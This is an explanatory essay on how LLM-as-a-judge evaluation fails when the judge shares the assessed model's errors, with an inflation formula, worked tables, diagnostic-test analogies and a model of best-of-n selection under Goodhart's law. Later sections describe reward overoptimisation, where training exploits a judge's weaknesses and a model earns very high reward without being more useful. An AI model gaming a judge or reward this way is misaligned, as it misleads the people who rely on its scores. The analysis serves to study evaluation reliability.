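# How evaluation fails when a language model's own judgement replaces ground truth

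## What it means to replace an answer key with a model's judgement

To evaluate a language model (a program that replies to text with text, such as the one behind ChatGPT), someone has to decide which of its answers are correct. They can use an answer key for a multiple-choice exam or a set of tests for a piece of code. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have increasingly used a language model to decide instead, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The practice is cheap and often works well. Its characteristic failure occurs when the judging model makes the same mistakes as the model being tested and therefore marks those mistakes as correct.

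Suppose a model is asked how many integers x satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The solutions run from −14 to 4, so there are 19. The model finds the right range but miscounts and answers 20. Checked against an answer key, 20 is wrong. But a second copy of the same model, told to solve the problem and grade the answer, goes through the same steps, counts 20 again, and marks the answer correct.

The grading part of this story really happened. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed OpenAI's GPT-4 two answers to this question, 19 and 20, and told it to work out the solution itself before grading. GPT-4 reproduced the faulty answer's working, including the miscount, and chose 20. When they gave it only the question, it answered 19. So a judge, including a second copy of the model it is grading, can come to share an error in two ways. It may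 be unable to solve the problem, or it may be able to solve it but still follow the faulty reasoning it is supposed to check.

An *oracle* is a source that settles whether an answer is correct, such as an answer key, a program test, a proof checker or an agreed expert verdict. Its verdict on an answer is that answer's *true label*. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know or improve. A *judge* is a language model that scores answers in place of an oracle, so its verdicts are a proxy for true labels. In *self-evaluation*, the judge is the same model that produced the answer. A *shared error* occurs when the judge and the assessed model get a question wrong in the same way, as with the count of 20 above.

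Human verdicts can be a less consistent source of ground truth than an answer key. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) used human verdicts as the ground truth for a model's answers to trivia questions, and had two people grade some of the answers separately. The two graders' agreement was 0.88 on ordinary factual questions and 0.75 on questions chosen for their ambiguity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When a question has several defensible readings, the label treated as true depends partly on which reading the graders had in mind.

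### How a judge works

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a particular prompt, the written instruction that comes before the material to be assessed. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item to assess, C is the accompanying context, such as a list of criteria or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. Trouble arises when C does not contain the correct answer, because the verdict then has to rest on what the judge learned in training.

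The verdict can take several forms. For questions with a definite answer, the prompt may ask for "correct" or "incorrect", and a short program reads the word. Zheng and colleagues also wrote prompts for a score and for a choice between two answers. For a score, the judge gives a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. For a choice, it is given a question with answers A and B, explains its reasoning, and ends with a letter for A, B or a tie. The pairwise prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is only one of these six factors, so a win doesn't mean the judge found the answer correct. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces this prompt almost word for word.

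Any of these prompts can include a *reference answer* for the judge to compare against. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions, with the answers to each question shown in both orders, for a total of twenty gradings. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

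In that test, however, GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, before seeing the answers it would grade, so the reference did not come from an oracle. The improvement therefore came from keeping the judge from following faulty reasoning in those answers, and the method can't help with problems GPT-4 gets wrong by itself. A reference from an oracle can prevent both kinds of error, provided the judge uses it.

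A judge that is given a reference answer usually relies on it, but not always. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a paper on how models handle unclear questions, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a reference for each question and reports one error in 30 verdicts checked by hand. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference took it to be about the cast of the 2003 film. The model under test took the more obvious reading and named the characters in the story. The judge set the reference aside, relied on its own knowledge, and passed the answer. That was arguably reasonable, but it shows that supplying a true answer does not guarantee a verdict based on it. References also matter for longer writing. *RAVEL* (2026) removed parts of a judge's prompt one at a time and compared the judge's preferences with human ones. A high-quality reference mattered most, with a gain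 of 36% on the end-to-end writing task.

Some newer judges gather evidence before they decide, by running the code, opening the file or looking up the cited source. The survey by You and colleagues is mostly about such judges. When a judge runs a test and reports the result, the test serves as an oracle for that part of the question, but another language model's opinion does not.

### When the judge grades itself

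Automated systems routinely evaluate their own work. A coding program reviews a change it has written, and a medical assistant checks whether its advice included the necessary warnings. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied how reliable such checks are. They asked each of ten models to produce something that met a stated criterion, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked the same model whether it had done so. This measures agreement between the model's two roles and needs no true labels. They then compared this agreement with a catalogue of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

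The models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical exam performance. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the study covered only ten models and, within any single model, agreement on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. A model that tends to answer "yes" would also look self-consistent, and the study could not fully rule out this explanation. But the finding is at least a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a sign that the work is right.

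A model can score well as a judge of its own answers while still approving many of its own errors. In the trivia experiment by Ilia and Aziz, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was among the good judges of its own answers, as measured by F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct answers that the judge passed with the share of passed answers that were correct. A lenient judge can get a high F1. If a model is right 70% of the time and the judge passes every answer, F1 is 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or about 0.82, even though the judge has caught no errors.

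### Why judges came into use

The alternatives were expensive or crude. Zheng and colleagues paid their human graders, mostly graduate students, 20 dollars for judging 20 questions. One study can afford a dollar a question, but that rate is prohibitive for a company that wants to grade every version of a model on thousands of questions, or to grade continuously during training. Older automatic methods cost almost nothing, but they mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference. This is of little use for a travel blog post or a piece of advice, because there are too many good answers and most of them look nothing like the reference.

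"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) argued that a language model could grade answers where no answer key exists. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers with those of 58 human graders. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time on the first part, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

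This result did a great deal to make model judges respectable, but it measures agreement with human preferences, which is different from correctness. The same paper that reports 85% agreement also reports the 14 failures out of 20 on mathematics. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two models were closely matched, which is usually when people need a judge, to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

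The use of language models as judges has grown quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% used a language model as a judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. The study also used language models to read the papers, and they matched human readers about 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge. It excluded tasks that can be scored by running a program or matching an exact answer, so its figures mostly describe work that had no easy automatic check.

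The survey by Ilia and Aziz is smaller but deals more directly with correctness. They collected 67 papers on estimating how confident a model should be in its answers, which requires labels of right and wrong. Of these papers, 61 (91%) labelled answers automatically. The most common method was to use a language model, as 26 papers did, and the rest used various kinds of text matching. Fourteen of the 61 compared their automatic labels with human ones. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it by rules of thumb.

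### Goodhart's law

Besides going unchecked, a proxy can cause problems through how people use it, as economists recognised long before language models existed. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing the money supply, and it went badly. Charles Goodhart drew a general lesson from this in *Problems of monetary management* (1975). He wrote that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (original wording as given by Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In the monetary case, if officials try to control one type of financial asset, banks can easily devise new types (McIntyre, 2000), and the figure for the original type no longer means what it did.

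The most quoted version is shorter and more general: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, following an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. "Ceases" is too strong for what usually happens. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a metric that helps to improve a system up to a point, and that people then push until further effort is useless or harmful. They also distinguish several ways this happens, and the distinctions matter when applied to a selection process.

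### Measuring, selecting and training

People use a judge's verdicts to *measure*, *select* and *train*. They measure a model by reporting what share of its answers the judge marked correct. They select by generating several answers and keeping the one with the best verdict. They train by using verdicts as a reward and adjusting the model so that answers like the approved ones become more likely. The same judge and prompt can serve all three purposes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that the models that supply rewards in training and the metrics that track performance do the same job, scoring generated text, although the researchers who work on them seldom cite each other.

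Measurement can go wrong with no optimisation anywhere. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The judge passes all 70, catches 18 of the 30 wrong answers, and passes the other 12 because it makes the same mistakes. The reported accuracy is 82%. Nobody has aimed at the score, the model has not changed, and Goodhart's law has nothing to do with it. A larger exam does not help either, since 10,000 questions of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of 82%. (Real judges also fail some correct answers, which pulls the score the other way; the inflation formula takes account of both.)

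Errors of this kind can change rankings as well as scores. When Ilia and Aziz ranked seven methods for estimating a model's confidence, the method that was best by human labels often came fourth to sixth under a poor automatic grader. The poor graders included simple text-matching rules, and language models generally did better, so the result does not show that language-model judges in general are unreliable. It does show that a poor grader can mislead even when it is used only to compare methods.

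Selecting answers by a judge's score can favour wrong answers that the judge rates too highly. In the inequality example, GPT-4 was given the answers 19 and 20 and chose 20, when a random choice would have kept the correct answer, 19, half the time. Selection can also work on a larger scale, where a model writes a hundred answers to a hard question and the one the judge scores highest is kept. Right answers may score well, but so will any wrong answer that the judge happens to overrate, and a hundred attempts are much more likely to include one than a single attempt. The judge is no worse than before, but the search has picked out the answers with high scores, including any that are mistakenly high.

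Using a judge to select answers leaves the model that writes them unchanged, but training on the judge's verdicts changes that model. If the verdicts are bad, the errors turn up in new answers even when no judge is present. Gehrmann describes an early case in which researchers rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text, and the generators learned to produce clumsy language that scored well. A language model is a far better grader than a word count, but its score is still a proxy, and the training process responds only to that score.

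Shared errors and Goodhart's effect can therefore occur separately. Training may exploit a judge's weaknesses even if the judge does not particularly resemble the model, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model will inflate the model's score even if nobody uses that score. When both problems are present, they compound, because the judge gives high scores to the mistakes the model already tends to make.

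Checking a judge against human labels on a sample of ordinary answers gives some evidence of how well it measures the quality of similar answers. It gives much less evidence of how well the judge will do on answers that a search or a training run has pushed toward high scores. A developer can easily go from measuring with a judge to selecting with it without noticing, for example by trying thirty prompts, scoring each with the judge, and reporting the best result.

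## How shared errors change a score

A judge is simplest to analyse when it answers each question itself and marks another model's answer correct if the two match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied judges this way in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice exams, where a program can check whether two models picked the same option. Real judges do more than match answers, but the effect of shared errors on this simple judge can be calculated exactly.

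### The inflation formula

Suppose the judge and the assessed model both answer every question on an exam. If both are right, their answers match and the assessed model correctly gets credit. If only the judge is right, the answers differ and the assessed model correctly gets none. If only the assessed model is right, the answers also differ, and the judge marks a correct answer wrong.

If both are wrong, the verdict depends on whether they made the same mistake. Two different wrong answers don't match, so the judge rejects the model's answer, as it should. Two identical wrong answers do match, and the judge passes the error. Writing P for the share of questions, this gives:

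Judged accuracy = P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer)

True accuracy = P(both right) + P(assessed model right, judge wrong)

*Inflation* is judged accuracy minus true accuracy. The questions that both get right cancel out, which leaves:

**Inflation = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(assessed model right, judge wrong)**

Shared errors raise the score, and it falls when the model correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong. Questions the judge gets right do not appear in the formula, because the judge grades them correctly whatever the model answers. The score can therefore differ from the model's true accuracy by at most the judge's error rate, so a judge that is right on 80% of questions can raise or lower the score by at most 20 percentage points.

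Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a more general version, which holds for any judge that passes or fails answers:

Inflation = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here b is the model's true accuracy, p is the share of its correct answers that the judge passes, and q is the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. The first product counts wrong answers that the judge passes, and the second counts correct answers that it fails.

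If p and q were the same for every model, the judge would misstate scores but still rank the models correctly, provided it did better than guessing. It would multiply the gap between any two models by p + q − 1. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.8, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 7. The order can change only when p or q differs between models, and shared errors cause such differences.

### One judge and two models

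Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions. Model A is right on 60%. It tends to be wrong on the same questions as the judge, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Model B is right on 70%, and its errors are independent of the judge's. When B and the judge are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer a third of the time, as expected by chance when a question has three wrong options.

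| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 56% |
| Only the judge right | 24% | 24% |
| Only the assessed model right | 4% | 14% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 14.4% | 2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1.6% | 4% |
| **True accuracy** | **60%** | **70%** |
| **Judged accuracy** | **70.4%** | **58%** |
| **Inflation** | **+10.4 points** | **−12 points** |

B is really 10 points better than A, but the judge scores it 12.4 points lower. A gains 14.4 points from shared errors and loses 4 for correct answers that the judge rejects, while B gains only 2 and loses 14. The judge passes 93% of A's correct answers (p) and rejects 64% of its wrong ones (q). For B, p is 80% and q is 93%. The judge is therefore more lenient with A, although it applies the same rule to both models.

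If A's errors had also been independent of the judge's, A would have scored 50.7%, and A and B would have been ranked correctly. A fails on the same questions as the judge and gives the same wrong answers, but failing on the same questions matters more here. If A kept that overlap in failed questions but matched the judge's wrong answers only a third of the time, it would still score 61.3%, ahead of B. If A instead failed independently of the judge but matched its wrong answer nine times in ten when both failed, it would score 55.2%, behind B.

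### Judging itself, or a better model

A deterministic model, one that always gives the same answer to the same question, scores 100% when graded against its own answers, regardless of its true accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of questions gains 20 points this way, and one that is right on 30% gains 70.

Most language models generate text with some randomness, so two attempts at a question may differ, and the score then measures consistency. Suppose a model is asked to count the integers in the earlier inequality problem. It answers 20 in 90% of attempts and 19, the correct count, in the other 10%. Two independent attempts will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), although the model is right only 10% of the time.

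A perfect model scores 80% under this judge, because it matches the judge only on the 80% of questions the judge gets right. A copy of the judge scores 100%. A model that is right on 90% of questions, with errors independent of the judge's, scores about 73%.

However, a model that is better than the judge doesn't always score below its true accuracy. Dorner and colleagues consider questions with only two possible answers and a set of models that are right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions. Each additional correct answer turns a match with the judge into a mismatch. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a model with 85% accuracy scores 95%, a model with 90% accuracy scores 90%, and a perfect model scores 80%. The first model's score is inflated, and the ranking of the three models is reversed.

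Real models do not fit this pattern exactly, but Kim and colleagues found that judges tended to score models weaker than themselves too high and stronger models too low.

### Why agreement does not reveal accuracy

An evaluator without an answer key can see how often a model and a judge give the same answer, but not how often each is right. In both cases below, the model and the judge agree 70% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time.

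| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 50% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0% | 20% |
| Only the judge right | 10% | 30% |
| Only the assessed model right | 20% | 0% |
| **Agreement between model and judge** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Model's true accuracy** | **90%** | **50%** |

The evaluator would see the same score in both cases. Even someone who knew the judge was right 80% of the time could say only that the model's accuracy was between 50% and 90%. Some true labels would narrow that range by showing how often the model and the judge are wrong together, but more questions scored only by the judge would not.

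Validation studies of judges usually report a different kind of agreement, the share of verdicts that match the true labels. This measure is more informative but can still mislead. In the worked example, the judge's verdicts are correct for 81.6% of A's answers and 84% of B's. A reader could not tell from these respectable figures that the judge has put the models in the wrong order.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a share r of a judge's verdicts match the true labels, inflation can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, for all but very high or very low true accuracies. Without further information, the judge's scores can therefore reliably rank two models only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that gap is 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing the right order would require agreement above 99% for every model.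 This is the worst case, in which all the judge's errors favour one model and count against the other. Errors in both directions on the same model partly cancel.

In one real evaluation, few of the judge's errors cancelled out. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests how well language models answer questions about statutes, compared a judge's grades for answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o with human grades. The judge and the humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so they agreed on 88.3%. But the judge rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that the humans rejected. GPT-4o therefore scored 62.1% by the judge's grades and 72.0% by the human ones, a difference of 9.9 points. If all the disagreements had gone the same way, the difference would have been 11.7 points, the largest possible at that level of agreement. The judge was stricter than the humans.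 For example, it rejected answers that fitted the facts but left out detail.

### The same problem in medical tests

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone used a language model as a judge. They often evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an accepted test that is itself imperfect. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such tests, warned about this practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). If a new test agrees poorly with the accepted one, it may be worse or better. The FDA says no statistical method can determine which from the comparison alone.

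Its worked example has 220 patients. The new test and the accepted test agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A definitive test shows that both are wrong on 7 of those 211, and that the new test is right on 8 of the 9 patients where they disagree. The new test is therefore right on 212 patients, and the inflation formula gives 7 − 8 = −1 patient. The overall score is almost right only because these two errors nearly cancel. The comparison misses 7 of the new test's 8 mistakes, and 8 of the 9 mistakes it attributes to the new test were made by the accepted test.

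Having an expert settle only the disagreements misses any errors the two tests share, because it assumes that both are right wherever they agree. The FDA advises against the method for this reason. In this example, it would put the new test's accuracy at 219 out of 220, or 99.5%, when it is really 96.4%. The same problem arises when an AI developer asks people to review only the answers a judge has rejected. With models A and B, this would restore every correct answer the judge had failed and raise the scores to 74.4% and 72%, but the wrong model would still come first.

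Agreement also depends on the mix of patients. When the FDA quadrupled the number of healthy people in its example and left both tests unchanged, overall agreement rose from 95.9% to 97.5%. But among patients who tested positive on the accepted test, the share who also tested positive on the new test fell from 90.9% to 76.8%. Likewise, a judge's agreement rate on one exam may not predict its agreement rate on another with a different mix of right and wrong answers.

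Errors in a reference can lower or raise a measured score, depending on whether they are independent of the errors in the method being tested. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier (a method that sorts cases into two groups) with a true accuracy of 80% and scored it against a reference that was 90% accurate. When their errors were independent, the classifier appeared to be 74% accurate. When the reference's errors all fell on cases that the classifier also got wrong, it appeared to be 90% accurate. Foody warns that researchers often cannot assume independence, especially when the classifier and the reference rely on the same process.

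A poor reference can make a test look nearly perfect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference detects only half of all typhoid cases and the new test detects 80%. If their errors are independent, the new test's measured detection rate is 80%, which is correct. If their errors are moderately dependent, the measured rate is 96%, because the cases the reference detects tend to be ones the new test also detects.

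In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) simulated two tests with a shared reference. They found that bias in the difference between the tests' error rates could be fairly small in realistic conditions. The bias became strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not, as is the case with models A and B.

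Menten and Lesaffre also show that errors in reference tests can make a good test look less accurate than it is. They analysed studies of a rapid dipstick for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. When they treated the reference tests as perfect, the dipstick gave a correct negative result for an estimated 76% to 79% of people without the disease. When they allowed for cases that the reference tests had missed, the estimate rose to 90% or 91%. Some of the dipstick's apparent false alarms were probably real infections. The higher figure depends on their statistical model and on expert opinion about the reference tests, since no perfect test was available.

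Statisticians have also tried to infer the accuracy of several imperfect tests from their pattern of agreement, without a definitive test. The *latent class models* they use usually assume that the tests err independently given the patient's true condition. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied what happens when that assumption fails. Two tests that share errors look more accurate than they are, and an independent third test looks less accurate. The FDA adds that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates of accuracy.

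Shared errors do not always distort a score seriously. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring the dependence between tests generally caused little bias, even when a shared influence on them was moderately strong. This is only limited reassurance about language models, because Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that three leading judges from different companies made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

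A reference can be independent and still make errors. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* draws this distinction for AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth on X-rays. If experts label the same X-rays that the AI system reads, their labels are not independent evidence of disease. A separate three-dimensional scan is independent, but it misses about a tenth of cases.

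For ranking models, the independence of a judge's errors can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a different judge is right on only 70% of questions, but its errors are independent of both A's and B's. If the judge and a model give the same answer one time in three when both are wrong, A scores 46% and B scores 52%. Both scores are far too low, but B correctly comes out ahead, whereas the more accurate judge put A ahead.

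### Where real judges depart from the simple model

A real judge usually reads the answer it is grading, so it may recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced. For example, finding two large numbers whose product is a given number is hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. This advantage of checking over producing, called the *generation–verification gap*, reduces the penalty on models that are better than their judge.

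The advantage can correct the ranking of A and B only if it also helps the judge reject shared errors. A judge that accepted every correct answer but still accepted the shared errors would give the same 74.4% and 72% as a review of rejected answers. If the judge instead corrected the same fraction of both kinds of mistake on questions it could not answer itself, it would have to correct more than about 55% of those mistakes before B moved ahead.

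Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, give reason to doubt that judges can generally do this. They found that a judge's ability to grade answers to a question was closely linked to its ability to answer that question. A judge could agree well with human graders overall and still struggle on the questions it could not answer. Only those questions affect inflation in the simple model, so matching is a fair approximation for them.

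Reading the answer can also lead a judge into errors. On the inequality problem, GPT-4 followed the answer's faulty working and accepted 20. A matching judge, which answers the problem first and then compares results, would have rejected it.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that weaker judges were much less able to reject wrong answers, and suggested that correct answers are generally easier to judge. Accepting wrong answers raises scores, most of all for models that give many of them, whereas the strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* lowered GPT-4o's scores. A correction made for one model may therefore be wrong for another, and Kim and colleagues recommend using true labels to calibrate error rates separately for each pair of model and judge.

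## Why selecting on a judge's score widens the error

So far the judge has graded answers it did not help choose. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes n answers to the same question, a judge scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. That answer tends to be better than average, but its score also tends to overstate its quality. We can estimate the size of both effects with a simple mathematical model.

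### The best of n answers

Write the judge's score S for an answer as its true quality Q plus a bias B, which is positive when the judge overrates the answer:

S = Q + B

Suppose that, across a model's answers to a question, Q and B are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations σ and τ. This judge is right on average, since it underrates answers as much as it overrates them.

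The scores then also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). Let m(n) be the expected value of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of n answers therefore has:

Expected score = m(n) × √(σ² + τ²)

Only part of that score is quality. Among answers with a given score, the average quality is the score times σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is quality's share of the variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this step in an appendix. Multiplying the two expressions gives:

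**Expected true quality = m(n) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)**

If true quality and the judge's bias both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of about 2.50 and an average true quality of about 1.25. If the bias has a standard deviation of 2 instead, the average score rises to about 3.95 and the average true quality falls to about 0.79.

| Answers compared | Score (τ = 1) | True quality (τ = 1) | Score (τ = 2) | True quality (τ = 2) |
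|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

Selection helps at every n in this model, but the gap between score and quality grows with n. The worse judge needs more than 200 answers to reach the quality that the better judge reaches with 16.

### Why an audit of ordinary answers does not carry over

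An audit of either judge on a random sample of answers would show an average error of zero, even though the judges overstate the answer they score highest out of 16 by 1.25 and 3.16 respectively. Auditing the selected answers would have revealed this error.

The correlation between a judge's scores and true quality is a better guide to the gain from selection than the judge's average error. It should be measured among answers to the same question, because those are the answers that selection compares. In the normal model, selecting on the judge's scores achieves a share of the possible gain equal to this correlation, which is 71% when τ = 1 and 45% when τ = 2.

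In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 with reference scores supplied with the data, using four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice, slightly less than the 27% the normal model predicts. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-5 gave the same score to about two-thirds of the pairs of answers.

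Asking a judge to compare answers directly can help. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that GPT-5 captured 61% of the possible gain when asked which answer was better, against 21% when it scored each answer separately. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the totals. The advantage was also less consistent with four answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, similarly found judges less reliable at picking one good result from several flawed ones than at comparing two.

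Selection can inflate a score even when every answer is graded against an answer key. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. The winning instructions scored well partly by luck, so the final score was higher than accuracy on questions the process had not used, by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

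Trying more candidates also increases the gain from this kind of luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated systems of equal true quality and reported the score of each system's best candidate on the same questions used to choose it. Trying 3 candidates inflated the score by 1.5 points, and trying 50 inflated it by 4. When two systems had different numbers of candidates, the one with more scored higher in 71% to 88% of comparisons.

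Using more questions reduces this luck, but if a judge consistently overrates confident answers, the candidate that produces the most confident ones will still tend to win.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
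- **Extremal.** Selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- **Causal.** Someone intervenes in a way that changes the proxy without changing the goal to match, as when a teacher alters students' grades.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

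The calculation above is the regressional variant, and it applies to every best-of-n system with an imperfect judge. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, and it occurs even when the proxy is unbiased. It is also the easiest variant to correct for. If quality and bias have equal variances, halving the score gives a correct estimate of quality. This doesn't improve the choice, because halving every score leaves the same answer on top. The correction also requires knowing the two variances, which takes true labels.

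The extremal variant applies when a large search finds answers unlike any that people used to check the judge. This can happen even if the model doesn't change, because a thousand attempts will include some very strange ones.

The causal variant arises when a developer notices that long answers score well and tells the model to write at length. It does not arise when the developer only picks from a fixed set of answers. The adversarial variant requires a person or system with an incentive to raise the score, such as a company competing on a leaderboard. Training a model on a judge's verdicts can create such an incentive.

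### When selection makes answers worse

Regressional error alone cannot make selection harmful in the normal model, so a decline in true quality requires something else. One possibility is that bias depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the two are independent. If c is their covariance, which is negative when the judge tends to overrate bad answers, then the average true quality of answers scoring above a high threshold is approximately the threshold times:

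(σ² + c) / (σ² + τ² + 2c)

They prove this for cases where quality varies more than bias, so the fraction is always positive and selection helps. But the same fraction applies to normal variables generally, and it is negative when σ² + c is below zero. If σ = 1, τ = 2 and c = −1.5, the best-scoring of 16 answers scores 2.50, as in the first example, but its quality is −0.62 instead of 1.25. The two judges' scores have the same distribution, so nobody could tell the judges apart without true labels.

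A modest number of labels would expose this harmful judge, because its scores are negatively correlated with quality even on ordinary answers. A judge that does well on ordinary answers and fails only on the highest-scoring ones is harder to detect.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separated a weak form of the law, in which pushing further on the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi define four outcomes according to what happens as the score threshold rises:

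| Outcome | What happens among the selected answers |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Scores stay correlated with quality, and quality rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but quality still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Average quality stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average quality falls to its minimum |

In the normal model, stricter selection on the judge's score keeps improving the remaining answers if quality varies more than bias, whatever their covariance, or if the two are independent. The judge still gets steadily worse at ranking those answers.

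The outcome depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a common example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if bias is independent of quality and light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises average quality without limit. If bias has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the selected answers returns to that of an ordinary answer, because their very high scores almost always come from a single very large error.

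Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in training, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy tails, a model can receive an arbitrarily high reward and almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original.

Their own tests suggest that heavy-tailed errors are not the usual problem today. The scores of two open reward models, which are trained to score answers by predicting human preferences, looked mostly light-tailed. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 cannot have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, because its errors have a maximum size.

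Light tails are no guarantee, though, if the size of the errors depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes random errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. At every level of quality this judge is unbiased. Yet if quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors on middling answers have one of 2, answers scoring above 5 are over 10,000 times more likely to be middling than truly excellent. Selecting harder can never raise average quality beyond the top of the middling range. (The paper says it returns to the average, but a direct calculation gives the top of the range.)

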